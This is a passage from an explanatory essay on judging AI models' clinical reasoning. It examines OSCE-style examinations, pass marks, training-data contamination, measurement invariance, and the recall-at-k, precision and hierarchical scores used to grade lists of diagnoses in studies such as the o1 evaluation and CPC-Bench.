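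Human skills aren't strongly correlated either, as the low reliability of a single station shows. But examiners have measured these correlations and can work out how many stations they need. Researchers have to measure them again for models, and may find a different pattern. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites an evaluation of 21 models that were markedly worse at drawing up a differential diagnosis than at naming the final one. Part of that gap may reflect the extra information available by the end of a case, but it is still a reason not to use a correct final diagnosis as a substitute for assessing the reasoning that should come before it.

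Running thousands of simulated consultations makes it much easier to generalise the results to similar cases, but it doesn't show how well a system performs a skill that none of the cases test.

### Questions that cost nothing

A student with ten minutes has to choose what to ask, and the examiner can learn something from that choice. A model in a typed chat often has no time limit. At the invented chest-pain station, it could ask all five discriminating questions and all seven routine ones, which would earn full marks on the plain checklist (12 out of 12), the weighted checklist (22 out of 22) and the schema (five branches out of five). The weighted and schema scores put the experienced doctor ahead of the novice only because neither asked every question.

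Whether it matters that a model asks about everything depends on what researchers claim it can do. Asking about everything is a good way to collect the information a doctor will need, possibly better than a hurried doctor's approach. But to show that a model can pick out the questions that matter, researchers need to discourage unnecessary ones, for example by capping the number of questions or deducting marks for irrelevant ones. Real patients also limit questioning, since someone in pain may give up after the fifteenth question, while a paid actor or a simulated-patient program won't.

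### What a pass mark means for a model

At the University of California, Los Angeles, fourth-year students must pass a clinical performance examination (CPX) of eight 15-minute stations to graduate. *Competency-based Standard Setting for a High-stakes Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (Lee, Hernandez and colleagues, 2018) describes how the pass mark changed. Until 2010, the school failed anyone who scored more than two standard deviations below the average, about 8% of students. It then chose fixed marks "in a rather arbitrary manner", and in most years nearly 30% failed.

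For 2016 the school used the modified Angoff method. Six clinicians estimated what percentage of minimally competent students would get each checklist item right. They based their idea of minimal competence on students they had met on the wards and would hesitate to pass or fail. They then adjusted their estimates after discussing them and looking at how earlier students had done. The averages gave an overall pass mark of 57%, down from 65%, and a pass mark for physical examination of 48%, down from 58%.

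Only 5% of students failed the school's examination in 2016 under the new pass marks, compared with 29% the year before. Part of that drop was due to the students themselves, because 16% (28 of the 170 whose national results were available) would have failed in 2016 under the old pass marks. Lee and colleagues call the evidence for the new pass marks strong, but of the seven students who failed the national clinical skills examination, only one had failed the school's examination under the new marks, and two would have failed under the old ones.

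So a pass mark is uncertain even for human candidates. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* points out that assessors may have very different borderline candidates in mind, and *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (2026) notes that no gold standard exists for checking the result. The Los Angeles clinicians had at least met borderline students, but nobody has supervised a borderline language model on a ward for a year and formed a view of what it can safely do.

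The 57% pass mark is also an average over history-taking, physical examination and dealing with the patient, and a model in a typed chat can't examine anyone. The 60% mark for history-taking alone avoids that problem, but it reflects what students tend to forget or run out of time for, and a model that scores 60% may have missed questions that hardly any student misses. A model that "passed" has therefore only scored above a number clinicians chose with students in mind.

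Borderline regression, the method used at Leeds, doesn't avoid the problem. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* notes that examiners can fit the regression line reliably only with many candidates. If researchers add AI models to the group, the line may move for everybody, but if they leave the models out, they are applying a standard fitted to people.

Licensing a doctor depends on much more than passing the examination. By the time students take it, their teachers have had years to notice whether they ask for help when out of their depth and admit mistakes. Graduates then usually work under senior doctors for several more years. The examination doesn't test for these habits because the training and supervision around it make that unnecessary. A developer who cites a pass as grounds for letting a model advise patients is relying on the examination without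 that training and supervision.

### Cases in the training data

Cook and Hatala list the prevention of cheating as one kind of evidence for validity. A language model can have an unfair advantage without anyone intending to cheat, if its developers unknowingly trained it on the cases. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a review of medical benchmarks, finds that many of them come from academic materials rather than clinical data, which increases this risk. Published CPX cases carry the same risk, and some are published with their checklists.

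An interview offers some protection against memorisation, since a model has to do more than recall an answer. But the few lines of case information posted at the door may be enough to identify the case. If a guidebook includes a case of a 55-year-old man with two weeks of intermittent chest pain, a model trained on it could go straight to the right questions and diagnosis. Students who use guidebooks gain a similar advantage, though none of them can memorise every published case.

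Contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions, is easier to allege than to prove. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski describes a dispute over a paper in *Nature Medicine* in which general-purpose models beat specialist medical tools on popular benchmarks. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the specialist tools, replied that the other models had already seen the questions. It had an interest in saying so, but it could still be right. Researchers can check by writing new cases and keeping them private, although outsiders then can't inspect the marking. They can also alter a published case so that the correct diagnosis changes. A model that still gives the published diagnosis has either memorised it or ignored the new facts.

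### When equal scores mean equal ability

Comparing a model's score with a student's assumes measurement invariance, which means that people or systems of equal ability have the same chance of each score whichever group they belong to. In the notation that Sühr and colleagues use, with *X* for the score, ξ for the ability and *g* for the group, the condition is

F(*X* | ξ = *y*, *g*) = F(*X* | ξ = *y*)

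where F gives the probability of scoring up to a given level. Once you know an examinee's ability, learning whether it is a student or a model should not change your prediction of the score.

A common simplification treats the score on each item *i* as a straight line:

*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here α is the starting level, λ is how strongly the item score depends on ability, and ε is random error. Invariance requires α, λ and the distribution of ε to be the same in both groups.

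Suppose that skill in choosing discriminating questions runs from 0 to 5. Students at the chest-pain station ask about four of the seven routine questions whatever their skill, so their expected score is 4 plus skill. Models ask all seven, so their expected score is 7 plus skill. A student who scores 9 then has a skill of 5, while a model with the same score has a skill of 2. Each point of skill adds one point to the score in both groups, but equal scores are misleading because models start three points higher.

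Researchers could test for invariance by giving the same stations to many students and many models, with the same markers, and fitting the equation to each group separately. If α or λ differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, invariance fails. They could also match students and models on total score and look for items that one group gets right more often, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. Matching would miss an advantage that models had on every item, because that advantage would also raise their total scores. A separate measure of ability, such as accuracy with real patients, would help reveal it.

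It is also unclear what should count as a single test-taker. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them derive from a few originals, so they are not comparable to 4,500 separate students. Researchers also disagree about whether to treat one model as an individual or as a population that can answer as a range of different people.

Written questions provide some indirect evidence. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, gave 13 models questions from the licensing examinations for American doctors and physician assistants. Whether a model got a question wrong correlated only weakly with how hard human candidates had found it, at 0.27 for the best-matching model on each examination. The probability that a model gave to the right answer tracked human difficulty slightly better,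 at 0.33 and 0.39. The models were much weaker than the best available, and a single right or wrong answer is too coarse a measure to correlate strongly with difficulty. Even so, the questions that people find hard seem to overlap only partly with those that models get wrong.

Invariance can fail even when only models are compared. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' performance on the same questions in English and other languages. On average, 48% of the items in a mathematics benchmark and 32% in a general-knowledge benchmark changed in difficulty relative to the other items. A CPX case translated from Korean may therefore not be the same test for a model as the original.

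### The case for using the examinations

The examinations are still useful for models, because many useful claims don't need measurement invariance. If a model fails to ask about effort in 40 of 100 interviews about chest pain, a doctor can see why that is worrying without any theory of what ability the model lacks. Claims like this one, about observed behaviour, need the least support. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's account to machine learning, makes the general point that broader inferences need stronger conditions and more evidence.

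The transcript of a clinical examination shows what the model asked and when, whereas a multiple-choice answer shows only which option it picked. If the examiners publish their criteria, anyone who objects to an item can rescore the interviews without it. When physicians interview the same actors as the model, their scores also give readers some idea of whether 60% is very poor or normal for that case.

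Mehandru, Miao and colleagues, writing in *npj Digital Medicine*, proposed adapting the format as "Artificial Intelligence Structured Clinical Examinations", with attention to how systems affect clinical work. Sühr and colleagues object to treating a model's score on a human test as a measurement of a human trait, but they accept that a benchmark can help to rank models and track progress.

A bad result also supports a firmer conclusion than a good one. If a model repeatedly overlooks an emergency, and researchers have ruled out faults in the patient program and the marking, the model is unfit to advise patients alone, whatever its other abilities. Spotting every emergency in the test does not establish that a model is fit to do so, because it may still fail in situations nobody thought to include.

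### The case against

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) accept that licensing examinations are useful proxies for human readiness, since examiners have refined them over decades by observing people. They see no compelling reason to assume that the same examinations are useful proxies for the readiness of models. They want researchers to check a benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which its scores reflect the ability that its users want to measure, before relying on it.

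One study matched each question in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US licensing examination, to ten hospital notes in which a physician had arrived at the same drug or diagnosis, then tested models on both. GPT-4 got 71% of the examination questions right but only 28% of the real cases, while Llama 3 got 54% and 48%. Across the seven models with published results, the correlation between the two scores works out at about −0.06, so a higher MedQA score did not predict better performance on the notes.

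Alaa and colleagues also looked at each model separately and found little connection between answering a question correctly and getting the matching cases right. When Llama 3 had answered a question correctly, it was right on 56% of the matching cases, not much above its average of 48%. But that average includes those same cases. The published figures imply that Llama 3 was right on only about 39% of cases matched to questions it had got wrong. For a model called PMY MedLlama, the corresponding rates are 45% and roughly 9%, while for GPT-4 there was almost no gap. So for some models, a correct answer did indicate that they could handle similar patients, even though the overall scores were useless for ranking.

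The experiment has other limits. The models are several generations old, GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and two patients with the same diagnosis may have little else in common. Also, only the examination questions came with answer options.

A CPX has no answer options and requires the model to find the facts itself, so it avoids two likely reasons for MedQA's poor showing. Alaa and colleagues anticipate this defence and reply that simulated consultations are still constructed tests, which somebody has to check against real cases in the same way. That seems right, and the human evidence on history-taking is hardly reassuring, since checklist scores predicted later practice poorly.

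Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, a perspective in *PLOS Medicine* about systems that gather information, use tools and decide what to do next. They would judge whether each of an agent's actions made sense at the time, whether it avoided unsafe steps, and whether it wasted resources. In a patient with abdominal pain, for example, the history guides the blood tests, and the results guide the scans and the treatment. An agent that reaches the right diagnosis after needless scans has not done as well as one that got there efficiently.

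A checklist already records some of this, so clinical examinations are better on this point than benchmarks that mark only the final answer. But Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also want markers to accept a range of safe routes, whereas a fixed checklist favours the route its writers had in mind. An ordinary checklist also allows points for routine questions to make up for a missed warning sign. The article contains no trial of the proposed approach, which would need realistic simulations and a lot of expert time.

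### Whether a written rationale shows the reasoning

The rubric by Jiang and colleagues, first published in September 2026, deals with some of these objections. Raters score a model's response from 1 to 5 in seven domains: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, the handling of time and trends, uncertainty, safety, and communication. Before anyone sees the responses, the case writers decide which questions are essential. A model that asks neither an essential question nor an acceptable alternative can score no more than 2 for seeking information. At the chest-pain station, a model that asked everything except whether effort brings on the pain would score 11 out of 12 on the plain checklist, but at most 2 out of 5 for seeking information if the case writers had marked that question as essential.

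To score 5, a model must also avoid unnecessary questions, which restores some of the pressure to choose questions carefully that a typed chat removes. A separate flag records safety-critical errors, and good marks elsewhere can't cancel it. If the model asks an essential question and the patient program wrongly withholds the answer, raters attribute the fault to the simulation, not the model. Jiang and colleagues describe the limit of 2 as a design choice. They have not yet tested whether raters agree or whether the scores relate to anything outside the rubric.

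They are careful to call what they score "expressed clinical reasoning". A model may produce a sensible explanation that omits what led to its answer. They cite work by Zeng and colleagues, who found that models often wrongly predicted how a change to their instructions would alter their output. A language model's account of itself is therefore weak evidence of how it works.

A model generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on what came before, so a rationale can influence the diagnosis only if it is written first. Even then, it may leave out some of what led to the diagnosis. A model might write that pain on climbing stairs suggests angina when the patient's age and sex alone would have produced the same diagnosis.

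To find out whether a model's stated reasons affected its diagnosis, researchers have to change the evidence. If the model cites chest pain on the stairs as its reason for diagnosing angina, they could rerun the case with pain after meals instead. If angina stays at the top of the list, the stated reason probably had little effect. Or they could change only the patient's sex. If the diagnosis changes and neither rationale mentions sex, the rationales have left out something that affected the diagnosis. These tests require many cases and repeated runs, because several findings may support the same diagnosis and a model's answers vary between runs.

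A rationale can be useful without passing such a test, since a doctor who reads it can check each claim against the patient. Students' explanations are also weak evidence of reasoning, because a student may settle on angina by instinct and then look for supporting findings while writing the patient note. Researchers can repeatedly give a model the same case with one fact changed and no memory of the earlier version, which examiners can't do with a student. They could therefore learn more about what drives a model's diagnoses than a medical school knows about what drives its students'.

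## What recall at k says about a list of candidate diagnoses

Most tests of AI diagnosis score the list of conditions a model names and ignore the model's reasons. The usual score, recall at *k*, is easy to compute, but a model can sometimes score highly from the complaint alone, before asking the patient anything.

### How the score works

Each case usually has one reference diagnosis, such as the one doctors eventually confirmed. Recall at *k* is then the share of cases in which the model's first *k* candidates include that diagnosis, and many researchers call it top-*k* accuracy. If the first five candidates include the reference diagnosis in 80 of 100 cases, recall at 5 is 0.80.

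Other cases have a set of reference diagnoses, such as every condition an expert thought worth considering. With *R* for that set and *L*ₖ for the model's first *k* candidates, the score for one case is

recall at *k* = |*R* ∩ *L*ₖ| / |*R*|

Recall at *k* is the fraction of the expert's diagnoses that appear among the model's first *k*. If the expert named eight conditions and the model's first five include three of them, recall at 5 is 3/8, or 0.375. The highest possible score in this case is 5/8, or 0.625. Researchers average recall over the cases. If every reference set contains just one diagnosis, each case's recall is 1 or 0, and the average is top-*k* accuracy.

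Recall can never fall as *k* grows, because the first ten candidates include the first five. A recall figure therefore means little without its *k*, and a model that names ten conditions has an advantage over a doctor who stops at three. Adding wrong candidates to a list lowers recall only if they push the right one out of the first *k*. Order within the first *k* has no effect, so if angina is the correct diagnosis, recall at five is the same whether it is listed first or fifth.

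Recall at k also counts every miss equally, whether the list left out a heart attack or a pulled muscle, so it can penalise good practice. Suppose a doctor has one place left on the list and could fill it with a harmless condition that 8% of such patients have, or with a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, which 1% have. Naming the harmless condition would raise average recall by 7 percentage points more than naming the tear, but many doctors would name the tear because it can kill within hours.

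Other measures fill some of these gaps. Precision at *k* is the share of the first *k* candidates that belong to the reference set, so padding the list lowers it. With one reference diagnosis and lists of exactly five, it equals recall divided by five and adds no information. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first candidate. Mean reciprocal rank scores each case 1 if the right diagnosis comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, or 0 if it is missing, then averages the scores.

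Calibration measures how well the probabilities a model assigns to its candidate diagnoses match how often those diagnoses are right. For example, about 70% of the diagnoses to which it assigns a 70% probability should turn out to be right. None of these measures accounts for how dangerous a condition is to miss. To include that, someone has to decide in advance which conditions a doctor must not miss in each case, and then calculate recall for those alone.

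### A chest-pain list with no interview

The five most common causes of chest pain, the complaint in the checklist example, might have probabilities of 0.35, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.08 (invented figures). A program that lists these five causes for every patient, without asking any questions, would then have a recall at 5 of 0.88.

Suppose a model interviews each patient and then puts the right diagnosis first in 70% of cases, second in 12%, third in 6%, fourth in 4% and fifth in 2%. Its recall at 5 is 0.94.

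| Measure | Complaint only | After the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at 5 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Recall at 3 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.54 | 0.79 |

The interview doubles top-1 accuracy but raises recall at 5 by only 6 points, from 0.88 to 0.94. That gain is useful because it halves the share of patients whose diagnosis is missing from the list. But a reader who saw only the 0.94 would probably attribute most of it to the interview.

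Researchers who want to attribute a model's recall to the interview therefore need a complaint-only baseline. They can give the same model only the patient's age, sex and complaint, ask for a list of the same length, and mark it by the same rules. Testing the model on the complete written case also helps, because it shows how much the interview could have added. *Hx2Dx* (2026), a benchmark in which models conduct the encounter themselves, is designed to measure how much accuracy they lose compared with reading the full record.

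A history can lower the score. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (2026) finds that predictions from the history are less accurate than predictions from the complaint by 14 points for "nonspecific chest pain" and 37 points for nausea and vomiting. In these categories the reference diagnosis restates the complaint, so a model that repeats what the patient said is scored as correct. A benchmark with many such cases would be a poor test of history-taking at any value of *k*.

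### How many cases are enough

A clinical examination might have twelve stations. A model that lists the right diagnosis in 10 of 12 cases scores 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 95% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). That range includes both figures in the chest-pain example, and also a model that misses nearly half of its diagnoses. The simplest textbook interval is

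*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the observed share and *n* the number of cases. For 10 of 12 it gives an upper limit of 104%, which is a good reason not to use it here.

The choice of measure affects how many cases a study needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall at 5 from 0.88 to 0.94, at the 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 350 cases with an interview and 350 without. Detecting the rise in top-1 accuracy from 0.35 to 0.70 would take about 30 of each. Using the same cases in both conditions can reduce these numbers.

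Running the same twelve cases a hundred times each gives a very precise estimate of how the model does on those twelve patients, but little information about how it would do on others.

### The o1 study

Many of the best-known results come from clinicopathological conferences, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923. In each one, an expert receives the history, examination and initial test results for a difficult case from Massachusetts General Hospital and works through the differential diagnosis in front of colleagues. The published case ends with the final diagnosis. Researchers have used these cases to test diagnostic programs since the 1950s.

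In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave 143 of these cases to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%. In 97.9% of cases, the list included the correct diagnosis or something very close or potentially helpful.

So the same 143 answers yield 52%, 78% or 98%, depending on where the diagnosis has to appear and how closely it has to match. The preprint, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), explains the matching. Two physicians gave each list a score from 0 to 5, where 5 meant that it contained the exact diagnosis and 0 that nothing on it was close. They agreed on 84% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. (The word "superhuman" did not survive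 into the title of the journal version.)

Comparisons between models are more informative when the same scoring rule applies to both. On 70 of the conferences, o1-preview listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6% of cases, and the older GPT-4 did so in 72.9%.

Some of the cases may have been in o1-preview's training data. Brodeur and colleagues compared conferences from before and after the end of its training period and found no significant difference in recall, which was 79.8% (87 of 109) for the earlier cases and 73.5% (25 of 34) for the later ones. But with only 34 later cases, the 95% confidence interval for their recall runs from about 57% to 85%, so memorisation could have raised recall on the earlier cases by many percentage points without producing a significant difference.

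In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, which *Science* also posted as an online letter, the blogger allenlimd objects more broadly that the instructions for the conference cases set no limit on the length of the list and the scoring did not penalize extra diagnoses. On 101 conferences, accuracy was 15 points higher when the right diagnosis could be anywhere in the first ten than when it had to come first. The scoring of test plans did not penalize excess either. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the plan was still rated "helpful".

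This seems a fair criticism of the conference results. It applies less to the study's experiment with 76 real emergency patients in Boston, where the full o1 model and two attending physicians could each name at most five diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing which came from the model. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

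| Information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| At admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

allenlimd writes that o1 put the correct diagnosis at the top of its list in 67.1% of cases at triage. That is a mistake, because a match anywhere among the five counted. The cap prevents the model from winning with a list of twenty, though it doesn't guarantee that the physicians filled all five places.

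The triage figures are close to a complaint-only baseline. According to allenlimd, the triage information was the complaint, vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, and a nurse's note. From this alone, o1 listed the diagnosis or something very close for 51 of the 76 patients. Adding the emergency doctor's assessment, which included a history and laboratory tests, raised the number to 55. One physician's count rose by five patients and the other's by two.

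The figures suggest that a conversational model could interview emergency patients badly and still get a respectable recall at 5. They don't show that the history hardly mattered, because recall at 5 would be the same even if the doctor's questions moved the right diagnosis from fifth place to first.

The study also scored dangerous diagnoses separately. Given only the opening information from 18 teaching cases, o1-preview named a median of 92% of the conditions that physicians had marked as ones not to miss, but in a quarter of the cases it named no more than 62%. It did not do significantly better than GPT-4, attending physicians or residents, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate advantage. On written reasoning in the same set of cases, o1-preview earned a perfect score on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. This large lead in written reasoning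 did not bring a detectable lead in naming the diagnoses not to miss, which is the measure that matters most to a patient with an emergency.

Brodeur and colleagues compared probability estimates for five primary-care cases with reference values from the medical literature. o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, or slightly better, and estimates from 553 clinicians varied much more. Five cases are far too few to establish how well calibrated the estimates are.

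### What the case already gives away

Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, built a larger benchmark, CPC-Bench, from 7,102 conferences. For 377 recent cases, they split the opening presentation into events, such as the patient's months at home before admission, and asked models for ten diagnoses after each. After the first event, OpenAI's o3 listed the correct diagnosis in 27% of cases. By the fifth, its accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points, compared with 15 for the older GPT-4o.

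The starting figure is far below the 67% for emergency patients at triage, even though o3 could list ten diagnoses and o1 only five. The conferences favour rare diseases and odd presentations of common ones, so the opening information does little to identify the diagnosis. A recall of 80% on such cases is more impressive than the same recall on everyday chest pain. This is another reason to report a baseline for each set of cases.

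The average position of the correct diagnosis improved by only 0.3 places for o3 between the first event and the last. A likely explanation is that the average leaves out cases where the correct diagnosis is missing from the list. As the model gets more information, hard diagnoses enter the list near the bottom and worsen the average, even while easier ones move up. Mean reciprocal rank avoids this by counting a missing diagnosis as zero.

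Buckley and colleagues also removed normal findings, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes. Top-1 accuracy fell by only about 2–3% on average, which is less than one might expect, since doctors often have to ask or look for these findings. Perhaps the conferences contain so many striking abnormal findings that the normal ones add little, in which case the result wouldn't apply to an ordinary consultation.

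The same researchers tested CaBot, a system they built on OpenAI models, on the referral letters of 72 patients with rare, undiagnosed conditions. CaBot got the broad category of disease right in 50 cases, named the specific disease or gene in 46, and put it first in 35. For 46 of the 72 patients, though, the reference diagnosis was only a suggestion that specialists had made from the records.

A bigger problem is that 46 of the 72 letters mentioned the diagnosis. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 38 of those cases (83%), but in only eight of the other 26 (31%). Referral letters also contained much of the diagnostic information for Hampton's outpatients in 1975. Naming a rare disease in those eight patients may still be very useful, because they had gone so long without a diagnosis.

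### When two lists count as a match

"Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" obviously match, but it is harder to decide whether "coronary artery disease" should count when the reference is "unstable angina", which comes on at rest and may lead to a heart attack. Accepting the broader term gives the model credit even though it hasn't identified the urgency, while rejecting it gives no credit for a sensible answer. The matching rule should therefore state how specific a candidate must be and whether the cause, site and severity must all be correct.

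Large benchmarks usually leave this judgement to an automated grader. Buckley and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which agreed with physicians' scores on 86% of 1,467 lists of diagnoses. That may be good enough for a rough estimate, but the 14% disagreement is larger than many differences between models. Grading errors that affect two models equally will mostly make a difference between them harder to detect, but a grader that gives too much credit to long or vague answers will inflate the score of whichever model writes them.

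The grader's instructions can be minimal. One common prompt contains only the two diagnoses and a yes-or-no question about whether the prediction is correct. It has no rule for near misses, so two graders could both follow it and produce different recall figures from the same lists.

### Why Rao and colleagues found such weak differentials

Two weeks before the o1 study appeared in *Science*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and found that models often failed more than 80% of questions about the differential diagnosis. But once they had all the information, all the models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study. Jiang and colleagues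 cite this evaluation in support of scoring the reasoning separately.

The 29 cases came from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in stages, with select-all-that-apply questions. Medical students compared the models' answers with the manual's answer key, and an answer earned full credit only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones.

Suppose a question offers ten conditions, five of which belong in the differential. A model that selects those five and one more has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.83, but it fails the question. A model that selects only four of the five also fails. If a model judges each option correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With 15 options, the figure is 21%. A model can therefore fail about 80% of questions and still judge individual conditions fairly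 well.

Recall at *k* does not penalize extra diagnoses, but this measure does. A long list like those in the conference experiment could score perfectly on recall at *k* and zero on this measure, so the two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest.

Strict scoring doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Rao and colleagues also report average accuracy, which apparently gives partial credit. On that measure, models scored about 21 points lower on differential questions than on final-diagnosis questions, after adjustment for the model and the patient's age and sex. That difference is still substantial, but much smaller than the gap in failure rates, which was more than 70 points for many models. *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (2023), an earlier study by the same group, scored ChatGPT by its proportion of correct responses on 36 cases from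 the same manual. ChatGPT also did worst on the initial differential and best on the final diagnosis, where it scored 76.9%.

Part of what remains must come from the tasks themselves. Deciding which conditions to consider before the test results are in leaves more room for reasonable disagreement than naming the one that fits. Rao and colleagues did not test physicians on the same questions, so nobody knows how often an experienced doctor would match the manual's answer key exactly. They also switched off the models' optional reasoning settings, which many users would leave on.

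Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". The failure rates can't show this, because a list that is too long counts as a failure just as one that is too short does. Separate figures for recall and precision would show it, because models that settled on one answer too early would have low recall and high precision.

The study's own summary score, PrIME-LLM, needs similar care. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy in five areas as the corners of a pentagon, and divide its area by that of a perfect pentagon. With *a* to *e* for the five accuracies, in the order in which they appear on the plot, this works out as

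(*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) / 5

A model with 90% accuracy in every area gets a PrIME-LLM score of 0.81, and one with 80% gets 0.64, so a difference of 0.10 in accuracy becomes 0.17 in the score. This largely explains why PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 while overall accuracy stayed between 0.81 and 0.90. The two measures ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The order of the areas around the pentagon has no clinical meaning, but changing it could change a model's score.

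### Scoring the whole list

The expert physician at a conference usually discusses several conditions, but recall of the final diagnosis counts only one. In *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) score models against a reference set of every condition the physician listed, plus the final diagnosis. They used 302 conferences from an earlier study of AMIE, Google's medical AI system, and converted each diagnosis to a code in a standard medical vocabulary so that synonyms would match. The reference sets have a median of eight conditions.

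Four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) each produced lists of up to seven diagnoses, under various settings. In a typical list, 19–27% of the coded diagnoses were in the reference set. When a model attempted each case five separate times, its five lists together included 29–36% of the reference conditions.

These figures are far below the 78% for o1-preview, but they measure something much harder. The codes have to match exactly, and a plausible diagnosis that the physician didn't mention gets no credit. The models also did the coding, so a coding error could make a good diagnosis count as a miss. It is hard to say whether 36% is poor without knowing how much two experts' diagnoses would overlap on the same case.

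The results are more useful for showing that precision and recall rank the set-ups differently. None of the five most precise set-ups was among the five with the best recall. The most precise, a version of GLM-4.7, had a precision of 0.27 but found only 29% of the reference conditions in five attempts. The set-up with the highest recall, a version of Qwen3.6-27B, found 36% with a precision of 0.20.

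When Le Bronnec and Yokota showed a model its earlier lists and required it to avoid repeating them, recall fell in seven of eight set-ups, although one might expect this method to find more conditions. Recall doesn't penalise padding, but the extra candidates don't necessarily help. A model that has already listed its best candidates may simply add worse ones.

*H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit for near misses, which it identifies as related diseases using ICD-10. This international classification arranges diseases in four levels, from broad chapters (such as diseases of the respiratory system) through sections and categories to specific subcategories. Each diagnosis is counted together with its three higher levels, and the score depends on how much the resulting sets overlap.

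If *C* is the expanded reference set and *Ĉ* the expanded set of candidates, then for each case

hierarchical precision = |*C* ∩ *Ĉ*| / |*Ĉ*|

hierarchical recall = |*C* ∩ *Ĉ*| / |*C*|

Lim and colleagues average each of these over the cases and then combine them into a single score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the average precision and *R* the average recall. Take a patient with influenza (code J11.1) and a list with a single candidate:

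| Candidate | Levels shared with influenza | Precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Viral pneumonia (J12.9) | Chapter and section | 2/4 |
| Upper respiratory infection (J06.9) | Chapter | 1/4 |
| Migraine (G43.9) | None | 0 |

Ordinary recall would give all three candidates zero, so this partial credit is better for testing whether a model has identified the general nature of an illness. But ICD-10 groups diseases by body system and cause, so closeness within it is a poor guide to how much harm an error would do. If a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack, angina earns half credit because both belong to the same section of heart diseases, while acid reflux earns nothing, yet the patient could go home untreated after either mistake.

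Lim and colleagues compared 22 models on 730 artificial patient records, asking each for five diagnoses based on the complaint and history. MediPhi, a small model with medical training, rose from 20th place on top-5 accuracy to second on the hierarchical score. They conclude that ordinary scoring undervalues specialised models. This conclusion depends heavily on MediPhi's result, since MedGemma, the other specialised model in the comparison, rose by only one place.

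MediPhi's jump in the ranking also looks bigger than it is, because small differences in hierarchical score moved models many places. MediPhi scored 0.353, and the model in tenth place scored 0.331. MediPhi's top five diagnoses included the right one in 67% of cases, compared with 84% for Claude Sonnet 4, which came first on both measures. A doctor looking for a second opinion might reasonably care more about that 17-point difference than about MediPhi's rank on the hierarchical score.

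### Scoring the evidence for each diagnosis

A model can list the right diagnosis for bad reasons, so one task in CPC-Bench asks models to give the findings for and against each diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues break the answer into statements with three parts, such as "angina; pain on climbing stairs; supports", and do the same with the expert's published discussion. Recall is the share of the expert's statements the model also made, and precision is the share of the model's statements the expert also made. This task is closer than a list of diagnoses to what an American patient note records. The scoring still penalises a model for a valid point the expert left out, and it tests only what the model writes, which may differ from what led to its answer.

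Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, changed the evidence instead of asking for an explanation. They hid different combinations of eight findings from each of a set of artificial patient records and measured how strongly a model preferred a diagnosis to its closest rival under each combination. This shows whether two findings together shift the model's preference more than each does alone, and in which direction.

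Five medical reviewers then judged 130 of the strongest effects, without knowing which model had produced them. They considered 111 clinically valid, eight questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid effects came from a group of 20 in which the absence of something had made a diagnosis more likely. For example, "no recent travel" increased support for asthma. Liao and colleagues deliberately included suspicious effects in the sample, so 11 in 130 doesn't estimate how often models go wrong. The five models were also small and well behind the best available.

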